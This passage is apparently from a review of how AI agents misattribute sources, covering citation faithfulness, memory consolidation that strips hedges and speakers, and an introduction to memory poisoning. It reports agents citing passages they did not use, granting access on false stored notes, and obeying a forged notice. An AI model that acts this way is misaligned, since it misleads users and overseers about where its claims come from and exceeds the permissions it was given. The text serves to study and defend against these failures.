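Part of the difficulty is that, as Ye and colleagues note, a role tag now indicates who is speaking, how far to trust the text, and what kind of text the model should write next. Ye has wondered whether source and security should be separate roles. The hotel's email could then carry one mark showing that it came from the hotel and another showing that it can't give instructions. If the user decided to let the hotel arrange the transfer, the harness could change only the second mark.

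## Facts credited to the wrong document

Role tags can't prevent the agent's mistake about free cancellation in the Lisbon example, because both hotels' offers arrived as tool output. The agent could read every tag correctly and still credit one hotel's terms to the other. An agent also makes a document error when it credits a document with something it learned in training. In either case, the fact itself may be true.

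### How a true answer gets a wrong source

*ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical agent that writes, "According to the patient's chart, empagliflozin reduced a mortality endpoint." A published trial of the drug supports the claim about mortality, but the chart contains only the patient's own diagnoses and medications. An ordinary fact checker compares the sentence with the chart and the trial together, finds support in the trial, and passes it. A doctor who trusts the sentence may mistake a result about trial participants for an observation about this patient.

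Checking the claim against the chart alone would catch this error, but it wouldn't catch a fact from training that the cited document happens to confirm. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model has to name the capital of Germany. One document states that it is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model cites the nightlife document, checking that document exposes the mistake. If the model answers from training and cites the first document because it agrees, the citation passes every check of content, although the document contributed nothing to the answer.

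Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the statement. They call finding a matching source after making the statement post-rationalization. This does little harm while the model's memory and the document agree, but documents change. An agent that gives a museum's opening hours from memory will keep giving the old hours after the museum changes them, while linking to the page that lists the new ones.

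### Matching each claim to its source

ProvenanceGuard, the system that Alvarez and colleagues built, checks an agent's finished answer against the saved outputs of its tools. It keeps the outputs separate, each with an identifier for its source, and so depends on records that stored memories often lack. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the answer into single claims.
2. It converts each claim and each source into a vector, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and picks the source whose vector points in the direction closest to the claim's.
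3. A language-inference model judges whether that source entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The system also checks that exact values in the claim, such as doses and dates, appear in the source.
4. A classifier combines these signals into a probability that the source supports the claim, and accepts the claim at 0.65 or above.
5. For each accepted claim, the system compares the source it picked with the one that the answer names or implies.

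If any claim fails, the system blocks the answer and tries to repair it.

The main test used 40 runs of a medical agent. ProvenanceGuard picked the right source for 85.8% of the 260 claims that had one. Each of these claims had at most two candidate sources, so guessing would have been right at least half the time. The system also blocked 138 of the 139 claims it should have blocked, along with 67 sound ones. MiniCheck, a checker that pools the evidence, was about as good at deciding what to block, so ProvenanceGuard's advantage is that it also identifies the source.

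Alvarez and colleagues then tried a harder set of 59 questions, with about ten candidate sources per claim, many on the same topic. The share of correct sources fell to 50.3%, and to 39.2% where the candidates included a similar chart or the wrong patient's chart. Both figures are well above chance for ten candidates, but too low for anyone who needs to know which patient a fact belongs to.

Each of the original runs drew on only patient records or only literature, so they couldn't be used to measure how well ProvenanceGuard catches mix-ups between the two. The researchers therefore generated 50 test cases from saved tool outputs and put one wrong attribution into each, for example by crediting a fact from a record to the literature. ProvenanceGuard caught all 50, but with a sample this small, its true detection rate could still be 93%, even for errors of this kind.

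These swaps were also easy to detect because each was explicit and undisguised. The last step of the check compares kinds of source, such as chart and literature, so it would probably miss a swap between two documents of the same kind, like the two hotels' offers.

### Citations in research reports

Research agents search the web and write long reports with links. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in this role on 130 research questions. A program extracted each cited sentence and its link, and checked whether the link opened. A language model then judged whether the linked page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence.

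For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. The share of citations whose page supported the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A working link to a page on the right subject is therefore only weak evidence that the sentence came from that page.

The researchers also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. The table gives the share of citations that passed the fact check.

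| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. An agent that has read more pages has more chances to mix them up, but it may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support. Reports based on two tool calls probably contain few citations, so the top row is the least certain.

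Part of the failure rate may come from the scoring. When a citation ended a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the agent meant it only for the last one. The score also doesn't separate facts credited to the wrong document from invented ones. A tester could tell them apart by checking each failed claim against every page the agent opened. If another page supports the claim, the agent probably cited the wrong document. If none does but the claim is true, it probably came from training.

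### Four words that move a citation

A more controlled experiment shows that a few copied words can send a citation to the wrong document. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model five passages per question and had it end each sentence with one citation. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. The researchers then copied four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

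The planted words moved 9–15% of citations in this way on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model did no better, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. Their training rewarded correct answers but gave no extra reward for citing the right passage.

Khan and Bhuyan describe about one citation in seven as unfaithful, which is a stronger claim than their experiment supports. The experiment measured how many citations can be moved by planting words in a passage, and the rate of wrong citations without planted words could be higher or lower. They also acknowledge that a model that cites the altered passage may only be following the instruction to use the passages, since that passage now contains the model's words.

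Wallat and colleagues used an earlier version of this test to get their widely quoted result that models post-rationalize up to 57% of citations. Their version had no control without planted words. Khan and Bhuyan show why one is needed by planting words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. All of the answers cited that passage before the words were planted, and 79–90% cited it somewhere afterwards, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

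Language models may cite the wrong document so easily because they rely on shallow matching. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examined which internal components of Llama 3.1 8B make it add a citation, and found that these components relied heavily on whether the document and the question mentioned the same people or things. The study used one document at a time, so it tells us more about when this model adds a citation than about how it chooses between documents.

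### Facts from training with a citation attached

A tester can find out whether a fact came from a document or from training by changing the document. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested six open models of up to 14 billion parameters this way. When a number, usually a date, appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, they replaced it in the passages with a false one and asked again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had relied on training, because the original was no longer in its input.

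Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from training. Within the Qwen family, the rate rose with model size, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. The four larger models in the study attached a citation to 89–100% of these remembered answers, about as often as they did to answers from the passages.

The rates depend on how wrong the false date is. For the largest Qwen model, the rate was 8.5% when the date was off by 2–5 years and 17.6% when it was off by 120–200 years, presumably because an absurd date is easier to reject. An early version of the test left the passages' titles unchanged, so a model could read the true year in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" even though the text below gave 2029. The researchers wrongly counted such answers as coming from memory. Correcting the mistake roughly halved the rates.

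In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave the passage's date, added the date from its training, and flagged the passage as apparently wrong. Users should want this response because it credits each date to the right source.

Programs that check whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying answers the model had given from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model choosing citations that agree with its remembered answers. That would make such answers impossible for these programs to detect in ordinary use, but it can't explain their failure here, because the researchers had removed the original date from every passage. The cited passage contradicted the answer, and a better checker should have detected the contradiction.

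The researchers had more success comparing the probabilities a model gave to the disputed number when it had the passages and when it didn't. The AUC averaged 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. But this comparison mostly detects what the model can recall without the passages. One Qwen model could produce the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the altered passage for 191 of these.

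Whether such a detector is worth using depends on the cost of its mistakes. If missing a remembered claim costs $c$ times as much as a false alarm, flagging claims pays only when

$$\text{precision} > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

where precision is the share of flags that are right. With equal costs, more than half the flags must be right, and the detector never got above 45%. If a miss costs three times as much, 25% is enough. At that ratio, flagging reduced the total cost by 32% for the largest Qwen model, but by nothing for three of the six models.

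### Looking for exposure in the model's internal state

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing et al., 2026) borrows the idea of reality monitoring to look for traces of training inside a model. It compares its internal state with and without a document, and tests whether the difference depends on whether the document was in the model's training data.

They run the model twice and record its hidden state (one layer's activations) at the last token of the input. For each layer $\ell$ they calculate a shift:

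$$\mathrm{LTS}_\ell = \langle h_\ell^{c} - h_\ell^{0},\; v_\ell \rangle$$

Here $h_\ell^{c}$ is the hidden state with the document, $h_\ell^{0}$ is the state without it, and $v_\ell$ is the direction along which the difference between the two varied most in a sample of 100 documents. The formula measures how far the document moves the model's state along that direction. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If each state had only two numbers, a difference of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) would give a shift of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A simple classifier then uses the shifts from about 10 to 23 layers, along with two weaker measures based on the model's output, to predict whether the model saw the document in training.

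Across nine models, the AUC for separating seen from unseen Wikipedia passages was 0.71–0.95. Methods based on the probability the model assigns to the text reached only 0.55–0.60. Removing the two output measures hardly changed the results, so the useful signal came from the models' internals.

The likelihood methods are a weak comparison, however, because they had no access to the model's internal state. A classifier that used the internal state for the document alone averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the full method, but did better than it on both Llama models.

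Yu and colleagues say their method detects whether a model saw a document in training, not which source it used for a given answer. A model can answer from the document it is given even if it also saw that document in training, and it can answer from memory when the document is new but resembles something it saw. In the altered-date experiment, the Qwen model followed the passage rather than its memory for most of the facts it knew.

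Even the evidence for exposure is uncertain. The "seen" passages came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018. The researchers describe these labels as likely exposure, not verified inclusion. All nine models came out in 2024, and their developers very probably trained them on later Wikipedia pages too, so the method may partly separate older pages from newer ones. Matching the passages by topic changed the results little, but that doesn't rule out an effect of age.

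The signal also disappeared on the MIMIR dataset, where the AUC was 0.48–0.55. The researchers attribute this to the seen and unseen documents coming from different collections, because the method needs two groups of similar text. They didn't test this explanation, and it is a little odd, because a difference in the kind of text would normally make two groups easier to separate. The method did well on a set of book excerpts, with an AUC of 0.84–0.97. Anyone using it on a new collection should first test it on documents from that collection whose training status is known.

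### Asking the model where its answer came from

The methods above let an outsider infer the source of an answer, but a user will usually just ask the model. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studies what four open models base their reply on when asked this. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question such as "What is the capital of France?", and then said whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. When the document named Paris, the models credited the document. When it was about snow on the hills, they still answered "Paris" but credited their own knowledge.

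After the models had answered, but before they were asked for their source, the researchers changed the intermediate results stored during reading. Replacing the results for the document never changed the reply about the source, even though the models could quote the new document. Replacing the results for the question and answer changed that reply every time, when the replacements came from a run with the same question and answer but a different document. The models evidently relied on traces of how they had processed the question and did not check the document again. This is closer to human reality monitoring than any measurement from outside the model. It also means that asking an agent for its source doesn't make it reread the source. A tester who wants the agent to reread it can ask for the supporting passage.

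The experiment doesn't show how accurate such replies are, because Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the model gave the expected reply. They also note that the traces may record whether a supporting document was available, not whether the model used it. When the document named Paris, the expected reply was that the answer came from the document, but the models could name the capital of France without it. A quotation would show that the document supports the answer, but a tester still has to change the document and ask again to learn whether the model depended on it.

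## Sources lost when agents store memories

In source amnesia, a person remembers a fact but not where it came from. Nothing about the fact shows that its source is missing, so the person has little reason to doubt it.

Agents easily lose sources when they store memories, because the stored notes have to be shorter than the conversations behind them. Words such as "my colleague thinks" are easy to cut, since the note still makes sense without them. An agent that cites the wrong hotel's offer can reopen both offers and correct itself, but an agent whose note has lost its source may have no original to check.

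### From a remark to an action

Suppose a user tells an agent in March, "Ana thinks Marta is probably looking after the conference budget until summer." In October, the user asks the agent to get a hotel bill approved. The agent sends the bill to Marta, who handed the budget over in July.

| Step | What the system holds | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Heard | The full sentence, in a dated user message | Nothing |
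| Extracted | "Marta is probably looking after the conference budget until summer" | Ana |
| Rewritten | "Marta looks after the conference budget" | The doubt and the end date |
| Merged | "Marta is responsible for conference spending" | The link to the conversation in March |
| Retrieved | The same note, among others about the user's work | Any sign that this note is weaker than the rest |
| Acted on | A request for approval in Marta's inbox | The chance to ask the user first |

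Some doubts can be lost before extraction begins. The agent may have reasoned in March that the user had heard this only from Ana and that it should check before sending Marta anything, but replied only "Noted." Many models lose such reasoning between turns, and if the consolidation step reads only the remaining messages, it can't include the agent's doubt in the note.

Discarding the reasoning can also remove the basis for the agent's own contributions. When an agent proposes a budget of 900 euros because most flights cost about that much, its reasoning shows that the number is an estimate, but the visible message may contain only the number. If the reasoning is kept, however, the extraction step could store its many guesses as facts. Developers could compare notes written from the same sessions with and without the reasoning, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

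Extraction can also create facts that nobody stated. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, includes rules against this. The extracting model must not store the assistant's speculation or anything that a question merely presupposes. For example, it must not turn "is my shoe broken?" into a note that the shoe is broken.

Memory products merge information differently. In *Agent Zero Memory*, Zhu and Wu (2026) compare ten existing memory systems with their own. By their account, Mem0 overwrites or deletes old facts and keeps no history of the change, Memobase deletes the original messages after processing them, and Zep keeps links to the original passages and marks contradicted facts as no longer valid. Zhu and Wu work for a company with a competing product, and they describe the systems' designs without testing whether the systems lose sources.

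Repeated merging can also damage the content. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents repeatedly consolidated records of past tasks into general lessons. Their performance sometimes improved briefly, then declined, in some cases below that of the same agents without memory. GPT-5.4 lost accuracy on 19 puzzles it could solve without memory, even though it had the correct solutions at every consolidation step. The researchers held the underlying records fixed and varied how the agents consolidated them, so consolidation was the likely cause.

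### Notes that sound more certain than the remark

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested an agent that relies on such notes. The agent controls access to files and must grant, deny or escalate each request. The four clearance levels are viewer, editor, admin and owner. Alice is only a viewer, but a user remarks in passing that she has become an admin.

Kwon tried five wordings of a remark about Alice. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, stored it as a plain fact every time, while a control store that kept every message word for word never did. Kwon describes the difference as hedged remarks turning into confident facts.

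This test doesn't fully support that description. None of the five remarks contains a hedge. For example, "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday" is casual but not uncertain. Kwon counted a note as rewritten if it gave Alice's clearance without a word such as "said" or "noted". The control store put the label "user:" before each message, which counted as an attribution, so none of its entries could count as rewritten. The test therefore shows that the two products dropped the speaker, but not that they removed any doubt.

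There is better evidence that expressions of doubt are also lost when agents store memories. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) gave Zep statements about twelve people. Zep stored "rumor has it" statements as plain fact for eleven of them, but never did so with "probably". It dropped the speaker all twelve times. The paper also cites an earlier study by Kwon, in which 55% of the notes made from conversational hearsay no longer showed how far to trust the claim, compared with 7% of those made from business email.

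Kwon tested which wording agents respond to by leaving out the store and putting different versions of the note directly into the agent's input. Every version falsely identified Alice as an admin. The table gives the share of requests the agents wrongly granted, across two Claude models, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B.

| Wording of the note | Wrong grants |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% for every model |
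| The same, attributed to a user | 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 79–81% for the others |
| The same, attributed to the "system of record" | 81% for every model |
| "Probably" an admin | 0–40% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0–40% |
| "A user thinks" | 0% for every model |
| Recorded but never verified | 0–1% |

An agent that fully believed the note would reach 81%, a figure that depends on Kwon's mix of requests. Naming a user as the source made little difference except for Haiku, but expressing doubt had a large effect. In a second task, where the note overstated a project's remaining budget, all five models again approved the same share of excessive expenses whether the note gave no source for the figure, attributed it to a user or attributed it to an official record.

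These agents may not have made source errors, since the note named its source and nobody asked the agents to name it. They gave the source almost no weight, perhaps partly because their instructions never specified whose statements about clearance to accept. Believing an official record is also reasonable when there is no way to check it. The result still matters for the design of memory stores, because perfectly preserving a note's source may not change what the agent does.

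Some expressions of doubt had hardly any effect. Four of the five models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like an unqualified statement. Their written explanations suggest different reasons. Explanations from GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the uncertainty in 19 grants, while those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the weak evidence in 18 of its 19 grants. A newer model, GPT-5.4, granted only 5% of requests when the note presented the claim as hearsay, so more capable models may handle this better.

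### Old facts and attempted fixes

An outdated note can also cause harm. Kwon wrote conversations in which Alice really had been promoted but later lost the promotion. When the same conversation mentioned the change, both products recorded it and the agent wrongly granted no requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, both kept the old fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Each percentage comes from only 16 requests.

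A memory store can't record a change it never receives, but it can record when it received the old fact. The published examples don't quite support Kwon's statement that the stored facts carried no trace of their age. The mem0 note gives an approximate date for the promotion, while the LangMem note has only "last week", which can't be interpreted a month later without knowing when the note was written.

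Kwon tried several ways to make the agent more careful. The table shows how each one affected wrong grants when the note was false and needless escalations when the note was correct.

| What the agent receives | Wrong grants | Needless escalations |
|---|---|---|
| The note as a flat fact | 77% | 0% |
| The note with an "unverified" label | 18–77% | 0–74% |
| An order not to trust the note | 0% | 100% |
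| The note and a reliable staff directory | 0% | 0% |

The label had no effect on two of the five models. The order prevented every wrong grant, but only because the agent stopped making decisions, even when the note was right. The three models that Kwon tested with a directory to check against made every decision correctly. This solution depends on the directory being right, as it always was in the experiment.

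Without an "unverified" label, keeping messages word for word did not help four of the five models, which granted just as many requests with the word-for-word store as with the two products. This may be because the original remark expressed no doubt to preserve.

Kwon had more success by instructing the extraction model to keep any hedge, attribution or sign of age. With hearsay, this reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10%. The agent still acted on users' confident statements, so the instruction didn't simply make every note vague.

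The scenarios are all artificial, the samples are small, and one researcher wrote the remarks, the tasks and the scoring. Three of the five main models date from 2024. The percentages can't show how often a working agent would make such a mistake.

### What working agents save

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that choose what to save. It tests sixteen models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, on 1,600 tasks. In each task, a user makes a doubtful claim during a short chat. The researchers then erase the conversation but keep the agent's notes, and ask three neutral questions in a new chat.

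One user believes that throwing things away is always wrong and recommends a method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saves this as the user's preference. When it later writes a decluttering guide for clients, it tells them to use "Sentimental Archiving" and catalogue everything they own.

In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording an opinion as a fact or a standing procedure. In 25.0%, the note dropped the source. Unlike Kwon's percentages, these come from agents that wrote their own notes during a conversation, although the researchers still scripted the users.

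Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it had not. Saving the claim probably didn't cause the whole difference, because an agent may be more likely to save a claim it already accepts. Comparing runs of the same task narrows the gap from 32.5 to 28.4 percentage points. This comparison controls for differences between tasks, but not for how readily the agent agreed during a particular run.

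Newer models fail much less often. Under Hermes-Agent, the rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But among the newest models in four families, it was still 40.8% when the agent had saved the claim and 16.8% when it had not.

Mao and colleagues also used a single score for whether later answers treated the claim as a fact or as the agent's own rule, so the results don't show how common each one is. An agent that adopts a user's opinion as its own rule makes an other-to-self error. If it treats the opinion as a fact, it has lost the source but hasn't necessarily attributed the opinion to a different one.

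The researchers tested remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. Without any correction, follow-up questions on the same subject led to failures in 36.3% of runs under Hermes-Agent. When the user retracted the claim in conversation, the failure rate fell only to 33.6%. Asking the agent to correct or delete the saved note lowered the rate to 30.3%, and telling it to treat every note as unverified lowered the rate to 27.8%.

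That last result looks better than what Kwon found with instructions to distrust memory, but Mao and colleagues didn't measure how often the agent also ignored notes it should have used. For example, a user who has told an agent about a nut allergy wouldn't want it to treat that note as unreliable.

### Guesses stored as observations

In the Marta example, a true report lost its source. An agent can also store its own guess and later read it as an observation, which is a self-to-other error spread over two sessions. The invented decision that Ward found in his agents' shared documents may have begun this way.

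In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) looked for such errors in Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes a short explanation after each failed attempt and reads it before the next. They connect the problem to failures of reality monitoring, in which people who confabulate mistake things they made up for things they perceived.

A study examined old logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo working in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Of the 50 tasks in which the agent wrote at least one explanation, 16 had what the study calls frozen memory, meaning that at least half of the explanations after the first were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 explanations from these tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 explanations discussed a tomato and a microwave, even though the simulator had restated the correct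 task before every attempt.

A score of zero out of 121 is so extreme that anyone who repeats the study should first rule out an error in the data. The researchers took the correct object from each task's file name, so a mismatch between the file names and the old logs would also produce a zero.

To see whether the notes did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks without memory. The agent solved two at the first attempt, after needing seven and eight attempts with its notes. It failed the other 14 within ten attempts, which the researchers take as a sign that those tasks were too hard. But their results table lists between 2 and 14 attempts to solve each task in the original logs, while counting none of them as solved. Only the two tasks that became easier are reasonably clear evidence that the notes did harm.

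The proposed fix replaces the agent's own diagnosis with facts. A program searches the log for actions that had no effect or that the agent kept repeating, and adds them to the request for the next explanation. The share of explanations that named the right object rose to 86%, and the agent solved three of the 16 tasks. The new request also restated the task, which may explain some of the improvement in naming the object.

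A newer model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object in all 142 of its explanations without this help, but solved only two tasks. The mistake may therefore be rare in current models, but many agents still work in a way that allows it. They write notes about their own work and later read them with no record of which parts they saw and which they concluded.

Agents also make guesses about users. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented person, such as a job, a hobby and a pet. The models then wrote texts such as a dating profile, a gift suggestion or a description of the person's home. A separate model judged each claim about the person. A human checked 400 of these judgments and agreed with 95% of them on whether the claim went too far.

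Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims were stereotypes or inventions. The share was 58% for descriptions of the home and 27% for gifts. Most of these claims do no harm when the model writes them, since anyone who asks a model to describe a flat it has never seen is asking it to invent. When asked directly what they could infer from the three facts, the models gave wrong answers less than 5% of the time.

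Such claims become harmful when an agent stores them. In a small pilot with two invented people, each model updated a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from about 18 inferred traits to 125. The five models that accumulated traits fastest removed at most 5% of them from one round to the next. GPT-5.5 kept the trait "urban professional lifestyle" even after the person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

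The models had instructions to preserve earlier traits, so the growth isn't surprising. It is more worrying that Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the person had contradicted it. They recommend labeling every stored trait as either stated by the user or inferred by the model. *BehaviorMem* (2026), a memory system for online shopping, similarly separates what customers did from revisable conclusions about what they are like.

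### Keeping the source with the note

A source label helps only if the next summary keeps it. Labels are easier to lose in English than in some other languages. Kwon points out that the grammar of many languages requires speakers to mark whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. In English these markers are optional, so a model can remove them and still have a grammatical sentence.

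Kwon tested whether a fixed format would make models less likely to drop a claim's source and degree of certainty. He wrote 60 claims in two forms, with this information either in brackets after the claim or in separate fields labelled "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY". Each model compressed eight notes to either 25 or 12 words, then read the result without being told which form it came from and judged whether it still presented the claim as uncertain or second-hand. The models therefore graded their own work, but Kwon also labelled 50 of the results by hand, and both sets of judgements favoured the separate fields.

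| Model | Kept with brackets | Kept with labelled fields |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.8% | 56.1% |

Kwon published a prediction in advance, then repeated the test with sixty new claims and found nearly the same difference for Haiku. Making the note longer without adding labels didn't help. The labels worked poorly when sources disagreed, as when a sales team named one office and a plan listed another, because the format had room for only one source. Even with labels, Haiku lost the information more than two-thirds of the time under these tight limits. When the note had more room, its form made little difference.

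Labelled fields help the source survive compression, but in *Manufactured Confidence* an "unverified" label often failed to change the agent's decision, while tentative wording in the claim itself usually changed it. Neither paper tests combining the two, but a developer could store the source in fields and have the harness write a suitably cautious sentence when it retrieves the note. For the March remark, that might be "In March, the user said that Ana thought Marta was probably covering the budget until summer."

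He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, propose a stricter system that gives every stored item a type, such as an observed event, someone's report, an interpretation or a hypothesis. It also records what the item came from, when it is valid and who may see it. An interpretation can build on a report, but nothing that rests on a model's guess can later become an observation. Before the agent says anything about itself or its user, a separate check tests whether stored evidence supports the statement.

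The system also deals with cases in which one source looks like several. If the agent summarises the March conversation twice, it may later find two notes about Marta and conclude that they confirm each other. For two notes $u$ and $v$, let $R_u$ and $R_v$ be the sets of accepted original sources behind them. The notes count as independent only if

$$R_u \neq \emptyset, \quad R_v \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad R_u \cap R_v = \emptyset$$

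Two notes count as independent if each has at least one accepted source and they have none in common. Both notes about Marta come from the same message, so they fail. But the rule can only compare sources inside the system. If Ana had told a colleague the same thing and the colleague had emailed the user, the notes would count as independent even though both originated with Ana.

He and Yu prove that their system lets no unsupported statement through if the software correctly identifies each claim in the agent's reply, the rules are right, and every message passes through the check. They note that a supported statement can still be false, because an authentic source may be wrong, and that an unsupported one can be true.

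For the night train note, such a system should stop the agent from saying "You ruled out night trains", since the only evidence is a stranger's blog. But the check on statements might not catch an agent that left night trains off the list without saying so. The system would also have trouble if the user had pasted the blog post into the chat, because the message would have come from the user and only its content would show that "I" meant someone else. Attackers can also cause problems by forging evidence.

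There is little evidence so far that the design works. He and Yu wrote 24 test cases by hand. Their system blocked or qualified all 19 unsafe statements and allowed all five supported ones, while a simpler rule based only on source labels let through 18 of the 19. These tests confirm that the program follows its rules when the claims are already structured. They involved no language model, so they don't show whether a model would assign the right types.

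Zhu and Wu's memory system is simpler in this respect. Every entry has a type of origin, a creation time and a pointer to the evidence, and an answer may cite only entries that the model has opened. They argue that this makes fabrication structurally impossible, but a model can open the right entry and still misreport it. The "dialogue" type also covers both the user's words and the agent's, so a reader has to follow the pointer to the original conversation to tell them apart.

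Their system answered 95.6% of questions correctly on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo, two widely used tests of long-term memory, about one percentage point better than earlier systems. These scores measure only whether answers are correct, and an agent can answer correctly while crediting the wrong person.

Keeping the original record helps little if the agent can't find the relevant part. In *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval with 2,000 questions about 1,207 recorded agent sessions. A search succeeded only if it returned all the necessary evidence within 2,048 tokens.

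When the researchers cut the records into fixed blocks of 512 tokens, the search succeeded for 53.7% of questions. Dividing the records along their natural boundaries, so that each piece came from a single tool call or output, raised this to 72.8%. The comparison somewhat favours the natural boundaries, because those pieces left out ordinary messages, which contained none of the answers. Adding a graph of the connections between pieces, such as one tool's output becoming another's input, raised the rate to 77.3%.

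The graph helped most, by 11.8 points, when the answer combined several facts from different places. Wang and colleagues found no detectable gain for questions about a single fact. The night train note came from one sentence on one page, so a pointer to that page would probably have worked as well as a full graph.

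## How planted memories exploit source errors

The note about night trains was an accident, but an agent that saves notes from whatever it reads also lets outsiders create such notes on purpose. In memory poisoning, someone plants content in an agent's stored memory to influence later sessions. A prompt injection within one session works only while the outside text is in the agent's input. Once the agent saves a planted note, however, the harness supplies it again whenever it looks relevant, often with less indication of its origin than the original text had.

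Psychologists have studied the human versions of this problem since the 1940s. Some of their experiments distinguish between people who don't know where a claim came from and people who know but are influenced anyway.

### Misleading details in people

Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 1,242 people slides of a traffic accident and then gave some of them misleading information about it. Those people did worse on later memory tests, which is known as the misinformation effect. In a typical experiment of this kind, people see a slide with a stop sign, and some later read a question that mentions "the yield sign" in passing. Those who read that question are much more likely to report having seen a yield sign.

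In 1989 Lindsay and Johnson, two of the psychologists behind the source-monitoring framework, tested whether the misinformation effect depends on how the memory questions are worded. Ayers and Reder describe the experiment in *A theoretical review of the misinformation effect* (1998). People saw a picture of a cluttered office and then read a description of it. For some of them, the description contained false details. One group answered yes or no to whether each object on a list had been in the picture. The other group said whether each object had been in the picture, the text, both or neither. The second group was much better at telling which objects had been in the picture.

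The usual explanation is that people can answer a yes-or-no question from familiarity, and an object they have just read about is familiar. A question about the source makes them look for details of where they came across it. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports the same pattern in 128 older adults. The text misled them on the yes-or-no test but not on the source test.

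However, people who can identify the source of a false detail may still have trouble recalling the true one. In a 1990 experiment by Lindsay, people watched slides with a recorded commentary and heard a second recording that contained false details. Before the test, they learned that anything they remembered from the second recording was wrong. When the two recordings were easy to confuse, people gave the false detail 27% of the time, against 9% for items with no misleading detail. When the second recording came two days later in a different voice, the figures were 13% and 10%, so people could mostly reject the false detail. But they still recalled the true detail less often than for items with no misleading detail (39% against 48%).

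Ayers and Reder distinguish the misinformation effect from source errors because people can give the misleading answer without being wrong about its source. Someone who has forgotten the stop sign may sensibly choose the yield sign they remember reading about, or may give the answer they think the experimenter wants.

### Would the same question help an agent?

An ordinary task resembles the yes-or-no test in that nobody asks the agent where its notes came from. When a user asks for the cheapest way to Rome, the agent uses whichever notes seem to apply. The night train example and the experiments on stored remarks suggest that agents have the same weakness as people.

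Whether the human remedy works for agents depends on what the memory store kept. If a note still has its source, or a pointer to the original conversation, asking about the source could prompt the agent to check it. If consolidation removed both, the agent can only guess. Even when the source is available, asking for the original passage would be safer, because the models that Afendulev and colleagues studied named their source without rereading it.

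Leong partly tested the idea in an experiment where GPT-5.5 stopped obeying a forged notice once its prompt told it to look for signs of forgery. But the notice was in full view at the time, and a prompt about forgery is a stronger hint than a neutral question about the source. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for planted memories, compares twelve defences and describes none of them as asking the agent for a source.

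A simple, direct test would be to plant the same false note with its true source, with a pointer to the source, and with neither. In half the runs, the tester would ask the agent for the source of each note before the task. If Lindsay and Johnson's result applies to agents, asking should help in the first two conditions and do little in the third.

### When a warning comes loose

In the sleeper effect, a message from a discredited source becomes more persuasive over time. Carl Hovland and colleagues noticed a delayed effect of this kind during the Second World War, when an army propaganda film changed American soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days.

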